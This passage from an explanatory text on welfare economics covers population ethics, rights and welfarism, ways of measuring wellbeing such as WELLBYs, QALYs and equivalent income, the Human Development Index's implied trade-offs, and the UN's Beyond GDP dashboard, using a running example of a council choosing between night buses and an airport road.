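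The two arguments differ less if the observer is cautious, and an observer who is extremely averse to risk will rank societies almost exactly as the minimum rule does. For the transport projects, an observer whose utility is the logarithm of income chooses the buses. An observer whose utility equals life satisfaction chooses the road, because average satisfaction is 6.693 with the road and 6.690 with the buses. The minimum rule applied to the same scores favours the buses. The veil makes the choice impartial, but the result still depends on the utility scale and the attitude to risk we give the observer.

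### When the number of people changes

With a fixed population, total and average welfare always give the same ranking, but they can differ when a policy affects how many people exist. Suppose a region of a million people at welfare level 8 could allow another million to exist at level 6, without affecting anyone already there. Total welfare rises from 8 million to 14 million, while the average falls from 8 to 7, so the average treats adding a million good lives as a loss. But the total also ranks 100 million people at level 0.1 above the original million, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". This conclusion is hard to avoid even without adding up welfare. Suppose we add to the original million a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, and then share welfare out equally. If neither step makes things worse, a huge population with very low welfare is at least as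 good as the original million. A compromise, critical-level utilitarianism, counts each person's welfare relative to a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 2, adding the million at level 6 is an improvement, and the 100 million at level 0.1 are far worse than the original million. But adding a million people at level 1 also counts as a loss, even though their lives are worth living. Comparing totals for populations of different sizes also requires a welfare scale with a meaningful zero, which isn't needed when the population is fixed.

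### Rights and opportunities

Every formula so far is welfarist, and Sen also attacked welfarism itself. His 1970 "liberal paradox" concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

1. Whether the prude reads it or nobody does is the prude's own business, so nobody reading it ranks higher.
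2. Whether the neighbour reads it or nobody does is the neighbour's business, so the neighbour reading it ranks higher.
3. Both would rather the prude read it than the neighbour, so by the Pareto condition that ranks higher.

These three rankings form a cycle. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that treating rights as constraints on society's ranking misdescribes them. People have a right to decide what they read, and others respect it by letting them decide, however society ranks the outcomes. That seems a better account of rights, but the conflict with the Pareto principle remains. If both people exercise their rights, the neighbour reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude read it.

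Sen's other challenge applies even without meddlesome preferences. Suppose a tax lowers a rich person's welfare from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. In another case, a miserable person rises from 4 to 7 by torturing a happy one, who falls from 10 to 8. A welfarist who approves of the tax must also judge the torture an improvement, because the welfare levels are the same. A society that allowed torture would frighten many other people, but that doesn't settle whether the torture is wrong when nobody else is affected. A council could instead rule out any option that violates rights and rank the rest by welfare.

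Hockett (2008) raises a more general objection in *Pareto versus Welfare*. Someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them, and those decisions are value judgements that can't be treated as just more preferences. Most economists leave out animals, for example, and surely not just because animals express no preference to be included. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to derive a formula from preferences alone, but it doesn't refute welfarism as a view about what makes outcomes good, since a welfarist can defend the choice of formula by argument.

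Some recent formulas take account of where inequalities come from. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, divide a population into types according to circumstances that people can't control, such as their parents' income. For each type s, they calculate the average utility U(s) of its members' incomes, and then combine the types:

V = −(1 ÷ θ) × ln[Σ q(s) × e^(−θ × U(s))]

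Here q(s) is the type's share of the population, and θ (theta) measures aversion to unequal opportunity. When θ is close to 0, V is close to average utility. As θ grows, V approaches the average utility of the worst-off type.

In their example, 20% of people have rich parents and a 90% chance of earning $2 instead of $1, while the other 80% have only a 40% chance, so half the population ends up with each income. With logarithmic utility, a utilitarian would consider this society as good as one where everyone had a 50% chance of earning $2. Both would be as good as giving everyone about $1.41. With θ at 5, the society with unequal chances is only as good as giving everyone about $1.37, while the one with equal chances stays at $1.41.

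Wienand and colleagues applied the formula to the United States, where the incomes of children born in the 1960s were more closely tied to their parents' incomes than those of children born in the 1950s. At low but plausible values of θ, social welfare did not fall correspondingly. Rankings of other cohorts and of regions also depended heavily on θ, and few held across even a small part of its range.

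## What counts as a person's welfare and how it is measured

Every formula in the previous section needs a number for each person. The transport example gave two such numbers, how much a resident would pay for a project and how much it would add to the resident's life satisfaction. Neither is simply the same as welfare. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it, and analysts often choose a measure because data for it are available.

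### Five candidates

Economists usually assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) defend this assumption by appealing to autonomy. If Philippe prefers his current mix of income and health to another, a planner who scores the other mix higher overrides his judgement about his own life.

Bentham thought welfare was happiness, meaning pleasant feelings minus unpleasant ones. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life, which can differ from how they feel from day to day. The parents of a newborn may be exhausted and irritable all week and still say their lives are going very well.

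Sen proposed judging welfare by what people are able to do and be, such as eating properly, moving around safely or taking part in public life. He called the range of these options open to a person their capability. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more.

Health is narrower than the other four. It is one part of a good life, but health services often use it alone because improving it is their job.

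### Four hard cases

People can get used to deprivation. Sen cited a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Measures of feelings and life satisfaction can mislead in the same way, and so can preferences, if people stop wanting what they can't have. Measures of capabilities do better here, but adaptation isn't always a mistake. Someone who has lost a leg and enjoys life as much as before may really be about as well off as before, and a list of what that person can no longer do would not show this.

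Expensive tastes raise the opposite problem. Ronald Dworkin imagined Louis, who deliberately develops a taste for rare food and wine and is then dissatisfied on an income that would satisfy anyone else. If a council measures welfare by satisfaction and gives priority to the worst off, it should send Louis money. Most people think Louis has no claim to this money, which is a reason to measure welfare by what people have or can do instead of how satisfied they are.

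A third difficulty is that people can want things because of false beliefs. Suppose a resident would pay £200 for the night buses because a leaflet wrongly said they would stop at the hospital where the resident works. Building the network gives the resident what they wanted but does them no good. Adler and Decancq would first "launder" preferences, replacing them with the ones people would have if they were well informed and consistent. Laundering can also remove preferences that seem unethical, such as sadistic ones. But nobody can observe a laundered preference, so the analyst has to guess, which brings back some of the planner's judgement that deference to preferences was supposed to keep out. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance* (2021) tells analysts not to rely on prices or observed choices where people probably mispredict what will be good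 for them, and to consider life satisfaction data instead.

Many preferences are about other people. In an example from Derek Parfit, someone meets a stranger with a fatal illness, hopes the stranger will recover and never hears of them again. The stranger recovers, which satisfies the preference, but it is hard to believe that this improves the life of the person who had it. One remedy is to count only people's preferences about their own lives, but it is unclear whether those include a parent's wishes for a child. Measuring happiness instead avoids Parfit's problem, but it still counts a bully's enjoyment of bullying as much as anyone else's enjoyment.

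This affects the transport decision. Suppose each high-income resident would pay £350 for the night buses out of sympathy for people who now walk home. Including that amount raises the buses' total from £300 to £650, above the road's £600. An analyst who is measuring welfare has good reason to leave it out, even though the sympathy is real and these residents would give up the money. The buses don't make the high-income residents' own lives go much better, and including the £350 would count the low-income residents' gain twice, once directly and once through other people's concern for them.

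### From a survey answer to a sum of money

The usual life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask it, according to Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, and some publish the results in national dashboards. British officials turn the answers into a value for a policy in three steps:

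1. They estimate how much the policy changes people's scores, by comparing people it affects with similar people it doesn't. Nobody asks respondents how much the policy has affected them.
2. They multiply the change by the number of people and the number of years. One point for one person for one year is a WELLBY, short for wellbeing year.
3. They multiply the number of WELLBYs by £13,000 (in 2019 prices).

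HM Treasury gives the example of a youth programme that 10,000 people start and 40% complete. Completing it raises life satisfaction by 0.4 points for a year. The programme therefore produces 1,600 WELLBYs, worth £20.8 million.

The £13,000 value is the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower figure keeps the WELLBY consistent with the official value of a year in full health, while the upper figure is based on evidence of what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The UK government kept the WELLBY in its 2026 appraisal manual, which refers analysts to the supplementary guidance for the latest value.

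Linking the WELLBY to the value of health requires deciding which life satisfaction score is no better than being dead. There is little evidence on this. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports a pilot survey of 128 people, in which the average answer was 1.3. If people in full health score about 8, a year of full health is then worth about 6.7 WELLBYs (8 minus 1.3).

Every WELLBY has the same price, whatever the person who gains it would pay. This changes the transport figures a good deal:

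| | Night buses: would pay | Night buses: WELLBY value | Airport road: would pay | Airport road: WELLBY value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income resident | £200 | £650 | £0 | £0 |
| Middle-income resident | £100 | £260 | £150 | £390 |
| High-income resident | £0 | £0 | £450 | £650 |
| Total | £300 | £910 | £600 | £1,040 |

The road still comes first, but only by 0.08 points to 0.07, instead of by two to one.

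Officials sometimes combine the two kinds of value. In another of HM Treasury's illustrations, an unemployed young person who finds a job gains £10,456 a year in income and 0.46 points of life satisfaction beyond what the income brings. The guidance multiplies the income by a distributional weight of 2.4, which gives £25,094, and adds an unweighted £5,980 for the life satisfaction. Weighting only the income is consistent because satisfaction scores, unlike pounds, already reflect how much a gain benefits the person.

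Analysts have to avoid counting the same effect twice. A treatment for back pain improves both health and life satisfaction, so they shouldn't value it once in each unit and add the results. They can also compare programmes by cost per WELLBY, which doesn't require the £13,000 value. HM Treasury compares a support programme that costs £2,000 per patient and raises life satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points over a year with another that costs £550 and raises it by 0.55. The first costs about £3,200 per WELLBY and the second £1,000.

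### Are the points evenly spaced?

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that a step from 5 to 6 is as large as a step from 8 to 9, but people's answers show only that 6 is better than 5 and 9 is better than 8.

Unequal steps between the scores for survey answers can change which of two groups has the higher average. Suppose everyone in one group is "pretty happy", while half of another group is "very happy" and half is "not too happy". If we score the three answers 0, 1 and 3, from worst to best, the mixed group has the higher average, by 1.5 to 1. If we score them 0, 2 and 3, the "pretty happy" group does, by 2 to 1.5.

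Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that the problem goes much further. In a 2016 draft, Bond and Lang compare two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B has the higher average however we score the three answers, as long as we keep them in order. But each answer covers a range of happiness, and the ranking can still reverse:

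1. Assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and set the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1. The shares in the table then imply an average of 0.50 for group A and 0.60 for group B.
2. They also imply that group B is more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.68 against 0.59. Its least happy 13% are worse off than the corresponding people in group A.
3. Now stretch the bottom of the scale, so that differences among unhappy people count for more. One way is to replace each level of happiness X with −e^(−cX), which keeps everyone in the same order. Once c is above about 1.75, group A has the higher average.

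Happiness has no natural unit, so Bond and Lang think the stretched scale represents the answers as well as the original does. Two bell curves with different spreads always cross, and in large samples the estimated spreads are almost never equal. So some stretch will reverse almost any ranking of two groups by average happiness, even if everyone uses the scale the same way. In the published version they examined nine prominent topics in happiness research, and the data did not meet the conditions for a firm ranking in any of them.

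Most replies accept the mathematics but argue that some ways of stretching the scale are far less plausible than others. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how 1,268 British adults space the points on a response scale. They asked half to treat the life satisfaction scale as evenly spaced and compared their answers with the other half's. They asked people to rate their height and weight from 0 to 10 and later to give the actual figures. They also let people use sliders to show how far apart they thought the points were, and 42% of those who did so chose equal steps. On an index where 0 means even steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole scale, the four estimates ranged from 0.105 to 0.151.

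On an 11-point scale, those values mean that a typical step is 30% to 45% larger or smaller than the average one, though Kaiser and Lepinteur call the departures from equal steps mild. The methods also gave different results for which steps are larger.

To see how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in a revised version of the paper, recalculated the results of 73 published wellbeing papers. About 25% of the results switch between positive and negative under some plausible spacing, and about 60% do if any spacing is allowed. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were more robust. The relative sizes of effects, such as how much income would make up for being unemployed, were much less reliable.

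One proposed way around the problem is to compare medians, since stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. That works for ranking groups, but a project that moves 5 people in 100 up a point may not change the median. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer use response times instead. People answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so the times give some information about where their feelings lie within the range an answer covers.

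The choice between the buses and the road depends on the relative sizes of the steps on the scale, and small differences in those sizes can reverse it. Suppose everyone who gains moves up one whole point, so that the buses move 5 in 100 low-income residents from 5 to 6, the road moves 5 in 100 high-income residents from 8 to 9, and middle-income residents who gain move from 7 to 8. If the step from 5 to 6 is 10% larger than average and the step from 8 to 9 is 10% smaller, the projects tie at 0.075. If the steps are any more uneven in that direction, the buses are ahead. The spacing that produces the tie scores only about 0.015 on the index, well below all four estimates. The road's lead is therefore too small to justify choosing it.

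Even if the steps on a life satisfaction scale are equal, one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's. Layard and Oparina accept that scores are not perfectly comparable between people, but argue that they must be largely comparable to correlate with people's circumstances as they do. This supports comparing averages across large groups, but not when a whole group has adapted to its circumstances, as the widows in Singur may have.

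### From a health questionnaire to a QALY

Health economists get the spacing of their scale from choices that people say they would make. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, in which 1 is a year in full health and 0 is being dead. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to decide which treatments to recommend to the National Health Service. A QALY estimate takes four steps:

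1. Patients fill in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with five levels for each, which makes 3,125 possible health states.
2. Members of the public say how bad such states would be. An interviewer might ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer is seven, the state scores 0.7. States that people consider worse than being dead score below 0.
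3. Researchers use a statistical model to extend the scores to every state. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, with six other researchers, based theirs on 1,200 interviews about 102 states.
4. Analysts multiply each score by the time a patient spends in that state.

If a medicine raises a patient's score from 0.6 to 0.7 for five years, it adds half a QALY. If it costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment, the cost is £24,000 per QALY. NICE compares such figures with a standard threshold, which rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 in April 2026. The government decided on the increase, and new regulations give ministers a limited power to set the threshold.

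NICE also gives priority to people who are badly off in health. If a condition causes patients to lose at least 12 QALYs over the rest of their lives, NICE multiplies the QALYs gained from treatment by 1.2, or by 1.7 if the loss is at least 18. Patients can also qualify for these higher weights by losing a large enough proportion of the healthy life they would otherwise have had.

Patients describe their own health, and members of the public then rate how good or bad that state of health is. Using the public's ratings keeps the measured benefit of a cure from shrinking when patients have adapted to their condition. The drawback is that people who have never used a wheelchair help decide how much a year of a wheelchair user's life counts, and they may well rate it lower than the wheelchair user would.

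A recent change shows how much these values can affect a medicine's estimated cost per QALY. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports that NICE adopted the new scores on 27 August 2026, replacing a set based on data from the early 1990s. NICE had already published a comparison of the two sets across 39 past decisions. With the new scores, the median cost per QALY fell by 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by 59% for medicines that treat other conditions without extending life, such as those for migraine and eczema, but that estimate comes from only 11 cases.

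For the same medicines, the new scores raised total QALYs both with and without treatment in every appraisal, probably because a year in imperfect health now counts for more. That favours medicines that add years of life and reduces the QALYs a medicine can add by improving the years a patient already has.

### Equivalent income

Marc Fleurbaey favours equivalent income, a measure that covers more than health but doesn't rely on a satisfaction scale. The analyst picks a reference level, such as full health, for everything except money. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with full health, they would find just as good as their actual income and health.

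Suppose Ann earns £25,000 and is healthy, while Bob earns £30,000 and has chronic back pain. Bob would give up at most £3,000 a year to be free of the pain, so his equivalent income is £27,000. Ann's is £25,000 because she is already healthy, so Bob is better off by this measure. A life satisfaction survey could give the opposite result if Ann rates her life 8 out of 10 and Bob rates his 6.

This measure works well in Louis's case. If he and a beer drinker have the same income, face the same prices and are both healthy, they have the same equivalent income, however dissatisfied Louis is. It works less well when people have adapted to their circumstances. Bob may offer only £3,000 because he has given up imagining life without pain.

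The result can also depend on the reference level. If we use back pain instead of full health, Bob's equivalent income is his £30,000. With back pain, Ann might need £40,000 to be as well off as she is now, so she would count as better off than Bob. The usual argument for full health is that two healthy people with the same income should count as equally well off, however much one of them would hate to be ill. That seems reasonable, but it is a view about what people can fairly claim from one another.

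Economists can also include people's attitudes to risk in measures of welfare. Two people may have the same income and health, and rank all combinations of income and health in the same order, while one is much more afraid of gambles. Equivalent income treats them as equally well off. Adler and Decancq describe a rival approach, based on von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, that can treat one as better off than the other.

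Wealth still influences the transport decision when welfare is measured by equivalent income. If the reference is a region with neither project, each resident's equivalent income is roughly their actual income plus what they would pay for the project. The total is £300 higher with the road, the same difference as before.

### Choosing a measure is a value judgement

In *Fairness and Well-Being Measurement* (2017), Fleurbaey and François Maniquet build fairness into the measure by requiring it to respect each person's own preferences and to compare people with different preferences by the resources they have. Two main kinds of measure satisfy their principles. One resembles equivalent income, and the other resembles the measure in the earlier example, where Ann's share of the bread and wine was as good to her as 40% of everything. Someone who thinks justice is about happiness would reject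 the second requirement and choose another measure, and more data about Ann and Bob would not settle who is right.

Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, agrees that choosing a notion of well-being is a value judgement, and adds that a second one can slip in when analysts put that notion into practice. An evaluator may argue that well-being is one thing and then measure another because the first is hard to observe. Many economists treat this substitution as a technical matter, but if the two do not move together, a policy can raise measured welfare while making people worse off by the evaluator's own standard. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, discussed in a later section, also argues that measures of well-being carry values.

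A council might agree with Sen that welfare is about what people are able to do, but rank a road and a night bus service by life satisfaction because a survey already collects it. If low-income residents have grown used to walking home at 3 a.m., the buses may add little to their scores while greatly widening the range of jobs they could take. The council would then build the road because its measure doesn't count what people are able to do.

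## National indices and dashboards

The definitions so far start with individuals and combine their gains and losses. Politicians who claim that a country is doing better usually cite a figure for the whole country instead, most often gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. It counts the flour in a loaf of bread only once, as part of the loaf's price.

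### What GDP leaves out

In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) draw on their time leading the governments of Iceland and Scotland. They point out that GDP rises when people cut down a forest or clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child. Free public services have no price, so statisticians generally value them at what they cost to provide. The night buses and the airport road cost the same, so they would add about the same amount to GDP at first, regardless of how much good each did.

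What a national measure includes is partly a matter of choice. The Soviet Union's national accounts counted only goods, not services, according to The Point, an Australian news site.

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income as defined above" (quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, 2026). He reasoned that the total shows neither how income is distributed nor how hard or unpleasant it was to earn.

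### When more output means more welfare

Under some conditions, growth does show that welfare has risen:

1. People buy a good until one more unit is worth only its price to them. So a small change in what someone consumes is worth, to that person, the change in each good multiplied by its price.
2. A social welfare function multiplies each person's gain by a welfare weight.
3. If everyone's weight is the same, the change in social welfare is that weight times the change in total consumption at constant prices. The two then rise and fall together.

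A rise in GDP indicates a rise in welfare only if people choose what is good for them and an extra pound is equally valuable whoever gets it. Cost-benefit analysis also makes the second assumption when it adds up gains and losses without weighting them. Things without a price, such as free time, unpaid care and clean air, must stay the same. GDP must also move in line with consumption, although it includes investment and exports and does not subtract the value of worn-out machines or depleted forests.

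The equal-weights condition matters less when growth is widely shared. If everyone's income rises by 2% and nothing else changes, that is a Pareto improvement.

*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, credits economic growth with lengthening lives and reducing infant deaths by helping to pay for health systems and schools. But health does not always improve as the economy grows. In Northern America, GDP per person grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, while healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic.

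### The Human Development Index

One response is to combine income with other things in a composite index, a single number calculated from several statistics. The best known is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It gives each country three scores between 0 and 1:

health: H = (L − 20) ÷ (85 − 20)

education: E = the average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (adults' average years of schooling ÷ 15)

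income: I = ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100)

HDI = (H × E × I)^(1/3)

L is life expectancy at birth and Y is national income per person, in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. UNDP adopted these upper and lower limits in 2014, and treats any value above an upper limit as equal to that limit. Until 2010 the HDI was the ordinary average of three scores, but UNDP began multiplying them because an ordinary average lets a high score in one area fully make up for a low score in another.

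The formula contains no price for a year of life, but it implies one. We can find it by asking how much extra income would keep the HDI the same if life expectancy fell by a year:

1. The HDI stays the same if H falls and I rises by the same percentage. Education drops out.
2. Losing a year of life expectancy lowers H by a fraction 1 ÷ (L − 20).
3. An extra dollar of income raises I by a fraction 1 ÷ (Y × ln(Y ÷ 100)).
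4. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the number of dollars needed:

value of a year = Y × ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

In a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, an extra year of life expectancy raises the score as much as about $58 of extra income per person, or 6% of income. In a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, the equivalent is about $6,190, or 10%. These equivalences are exact only for small changes. Above $75,000, extra income no longer raises the score, so it can't make up for a lost year.

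### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

Ravallion (2011) calculated these prices for the 2010 version of the index, which had different limits, in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, a year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person, so a policy that raised income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's HDI. A year was worth $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The price was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times higher.

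The price was so low because Zimbabwe's income, about $176, was barely above the 2010 lower limit of $163, so its income score was close to zero. A few cents raised that score by a large percentage, and percentage changes are what matter when scores are multiplied. With the present lower limit of $100, Zimbabwe's price would be just under $4, still only about 2% of its income.

Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them was meant to stop countries from making up for poor health with high income, but Ravallion also found that it lowered the price of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. With the limits unchanged, the new price equals the old one multiplied by I ÷ H, so it falls wherever a country's income score is below its health score. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, added that most users would not notice the drop in price, and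 that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the HDI by arguing that such trade-offs were not relevant to it and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. That seems a fair reply, because ranking a richer country against one with longer lives requires some exchange rate between income and length of life. The HDI is easier to defend if it is used only to describe countries and not to choose policies, since no government actually faces a choice between 52 cents and a year of life.

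Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that Ravallion's preferred alternative had more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. Zambrano traced both problems to particular assumptions and showed how to build an index without those assumptions.

### The UN's 31 indicators

A dashboard lists statistics separately, so it needs no exchange rates between them. In 2009 a commission set up by the French government and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being. It also urged them to report separately whether that well-being could last. In its report, the commission compared a single figure for current well-being and its sustainability to a car gauge that adds the speed to the remaining petrol.

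The UN's expert group, which included Stiglitz, built on that work. UN member states had asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP, and in May 2026 the group proposed 31:

| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, feeling safe after dark |
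| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, poverty, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Value of buildings and machines, trust in other people, natural resources |

The group preferred indicators that many countries already collect, and took almost half from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It measured results, such as children's reading skills, and left out most of the means of achieving them, such as research or well-run government. The data still have large gaps. Only 26% of countries have data on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark, and the figures for biodiversity stop in 2014.

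Choosing what goes on a dashboard still requires value judgements. Pakistan's delegate objected that the group measured peace only by deaths in conflict, which misses much of what people mean by peace and security.

### The missing headline number

The experts also wanted a headline number. They acknowledged that when some indicators improve and others get worse, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall, and that much of GDP's influence comes from being a single figure. Researchers at United Nations University similarly argue that a long, fragmented list of indicators often fails to influence decisions. The group recommended developing a few headline indicators, but its members could not agree which ones.

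They did describe two options. The first adjusts average household income for inequality. The second also lowers the result if a country does badly on health, the environment or other parts of life, by amounts that should reflect people's own preferences. Researchers have estimated these amounts for life expectancy, but not yet for some of the other parts. The second option resembles equivalent income, which Marc Fleurbaey helped to develop.

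Even the first option leaves a lot open. The group listed several measures of inequality that it could use, including the Gini index (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has it all), the Atkinson index and the share of income that goes to the richest 1%. A simple version would be:

adjusted income = average income × (1 − inequality) ÷ (1 − reference inequality)

The reference level is the same for both transport projects, so we can ignore it when ranking them. If we treat what residents would pay for a project as extra income, and assume that everyone within a group has the same income, the projects raise adjusted income per person by these amounts:

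| Measure of inequality | Night buses | Airport road |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | £144 | £100 |
| Atkinson index, with η at 1 | £232 | £100 |
| Share of the richest 1% | £100 | £196 |

The buses rank first if inequality is measured by the Gini or Atkinson index, but the road ranks first if it is measured by the richest 1%'s share, which is barely affected by what happens to the low-income group. A government could therefore get either result and still say it had "adjusted for inequality".

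### How governments have responded

Governments broadly welcomed the report but disagreed about how to use it. According to a United Nations transcript of the first session in May, a group of middle-income countries wanted the work used in deciding who gets cheap development loans. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not see that as its main purpose. Pakistan asked how anyone would weigh the indicators if money depended on them. Russia objected to subjective measures, which it feared could make countries lose access to finance, and China wanted objective ones to take priority.

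These disputes make it harder to agree on a single number. A country that could lose a loan has good reason to argue over each indicator's weight, whereas a list without a total puts no country's ranking directly at risk. In September, after more than 160 submissions, governments were still divided over whether to have no headline number, a few, or one composite index, according to the United Nations (2026). Talks resumed in November and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

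Some countries have gone ahead on their own. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. Iceland adopted 39 well-being indicators, and Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon cite its extension of parental leave to 12 months as an example of the approach in practice. The policy fits the indicators, but this doesn't show that they led the government to choose it. The UN group conceded that earlier efforts to move beyond GDP had limited influence on policy, and thought these efforts lasted best where governments built them into budgets.

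### Britain's seven headline measures

The UK publishes 59 measures of national well-being every year and updates seven headline measures every quarter. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gave these results in September:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GDP per head | Better |
| Share of energy from low-carbon sources | Better |
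| People with low life satisfaction | Better than five years ago |
| Trust in the UK government | Unchanged, at about 1 in 4 |
| Trust in other people | Broadly stable |
| Young people not in work, education or training | Worse |
| People's own reports of their health | Worse |

The statisticians concluded that progress had not been consistent, and did not give an overall verdict. (They also warned that the five-year comparison starts during the pandemic, which makes some improvements less impressive.)

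Concluding that life in Britain got slightly better because three measures improved and two got worse would turn the dashboard into an index that gives every measure the same weight and ignores the size of each change. The result would also depend on how the statisticians had divided up the list. If they had reported physical and mental health separately and both had got worse, the count would be three against three, even though people's lives would be the same.

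Someone who saw only GDP per head would miss the decline in health and the young people without work that the table shows, and a composite index alone might not show which of its parts had moved. A minister can use the dashboard to decide where to look for problems, but it is much less helpful for deciding how much income to give up to fix them. British officials go back to monetary values when they compare individual projects.

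The council has the same difficulty choosing between the buses and the road. Suppose it forecasts four of the UN's indicators. The road does better on household income, which rises by £60 a year per person instead of £20, and on average life satisfaction, which rises by 0.027 points instead of 0.023. The buses do better on emissions and on safety, with a rise of two percentage points in the share of residents who feel safe walking after dark, compared with no change for the road. If one project did better on all four indicators, the council could choose it without any weights. The road would score higher on the HDI, which includes income but not safety or emissions. The dashboard shows the council what it would give up with either project, but the council still has to decide whether safer streets and lower emissions are worth £40 a year per person and 0.004 points of life satisfaction.

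## Taking the weights from public opinion or existing policy

If welfare weights are value judgements, economists have no special authority to choose them. A council could instead ask the people it serves how much a gain to one resident should count relative to a gain to another. Or it could work out which weights would justify its country's existing taxes. Researchers have tried both, and the resulting weights differ enough to change which transport project ranks first.

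### Asking people directly

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults for Layard and Oparina. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and read how the rest of the country scores. They then said how important it is to raise someone's score by one point, depending on where that person starts. Moving someone from 2 to 3 counted as 100, and respondents set a slider between 0 and 100 for each higher step. (The question started at 2 because only about 1% of people in the UK score lower, and such lives are hard to imagine.)

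| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median weight | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Layard and Oparina summarised the answers with the isoelastic function, in which one more point for a person at level u has a weight proportional to u^(−α). Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log(weight) = constant − α × log(u)

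The line that best fits the typical answer has an α of 0.48. Value to society is then roughly the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction, which is much closer to a plain sum than to a rule that counts only the worst-off person's satisfaction.

That is still enough to reverse the choice between the buses and the road. The three groups of residents start at 5, 7 and 8, so their gains get weights of 72, 60 and 50:

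| | Weight | Night buses | Airport road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income group | 72 | 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 | 0 |
| Middle-income group | 60 | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 |
| High-income group | 50 | 0 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 |
| Total | | 4.8 | 4.3 |

Without weights, the road was ahead by 0.08 points to 0.07.

The buses' lead is fragile because they rank ahead only if α is above about 0.4. Layard and Oparina left the step from 2 to 3 out of their calculation because respondents didn't choose its weight. Including it lowers α to 0.39, which puts the road ahead again. They also dropped answers of zero, which have no logarithm. An estimate that keeps those answers gives an α of 0.42, and using means instead of medians gives 0.62.

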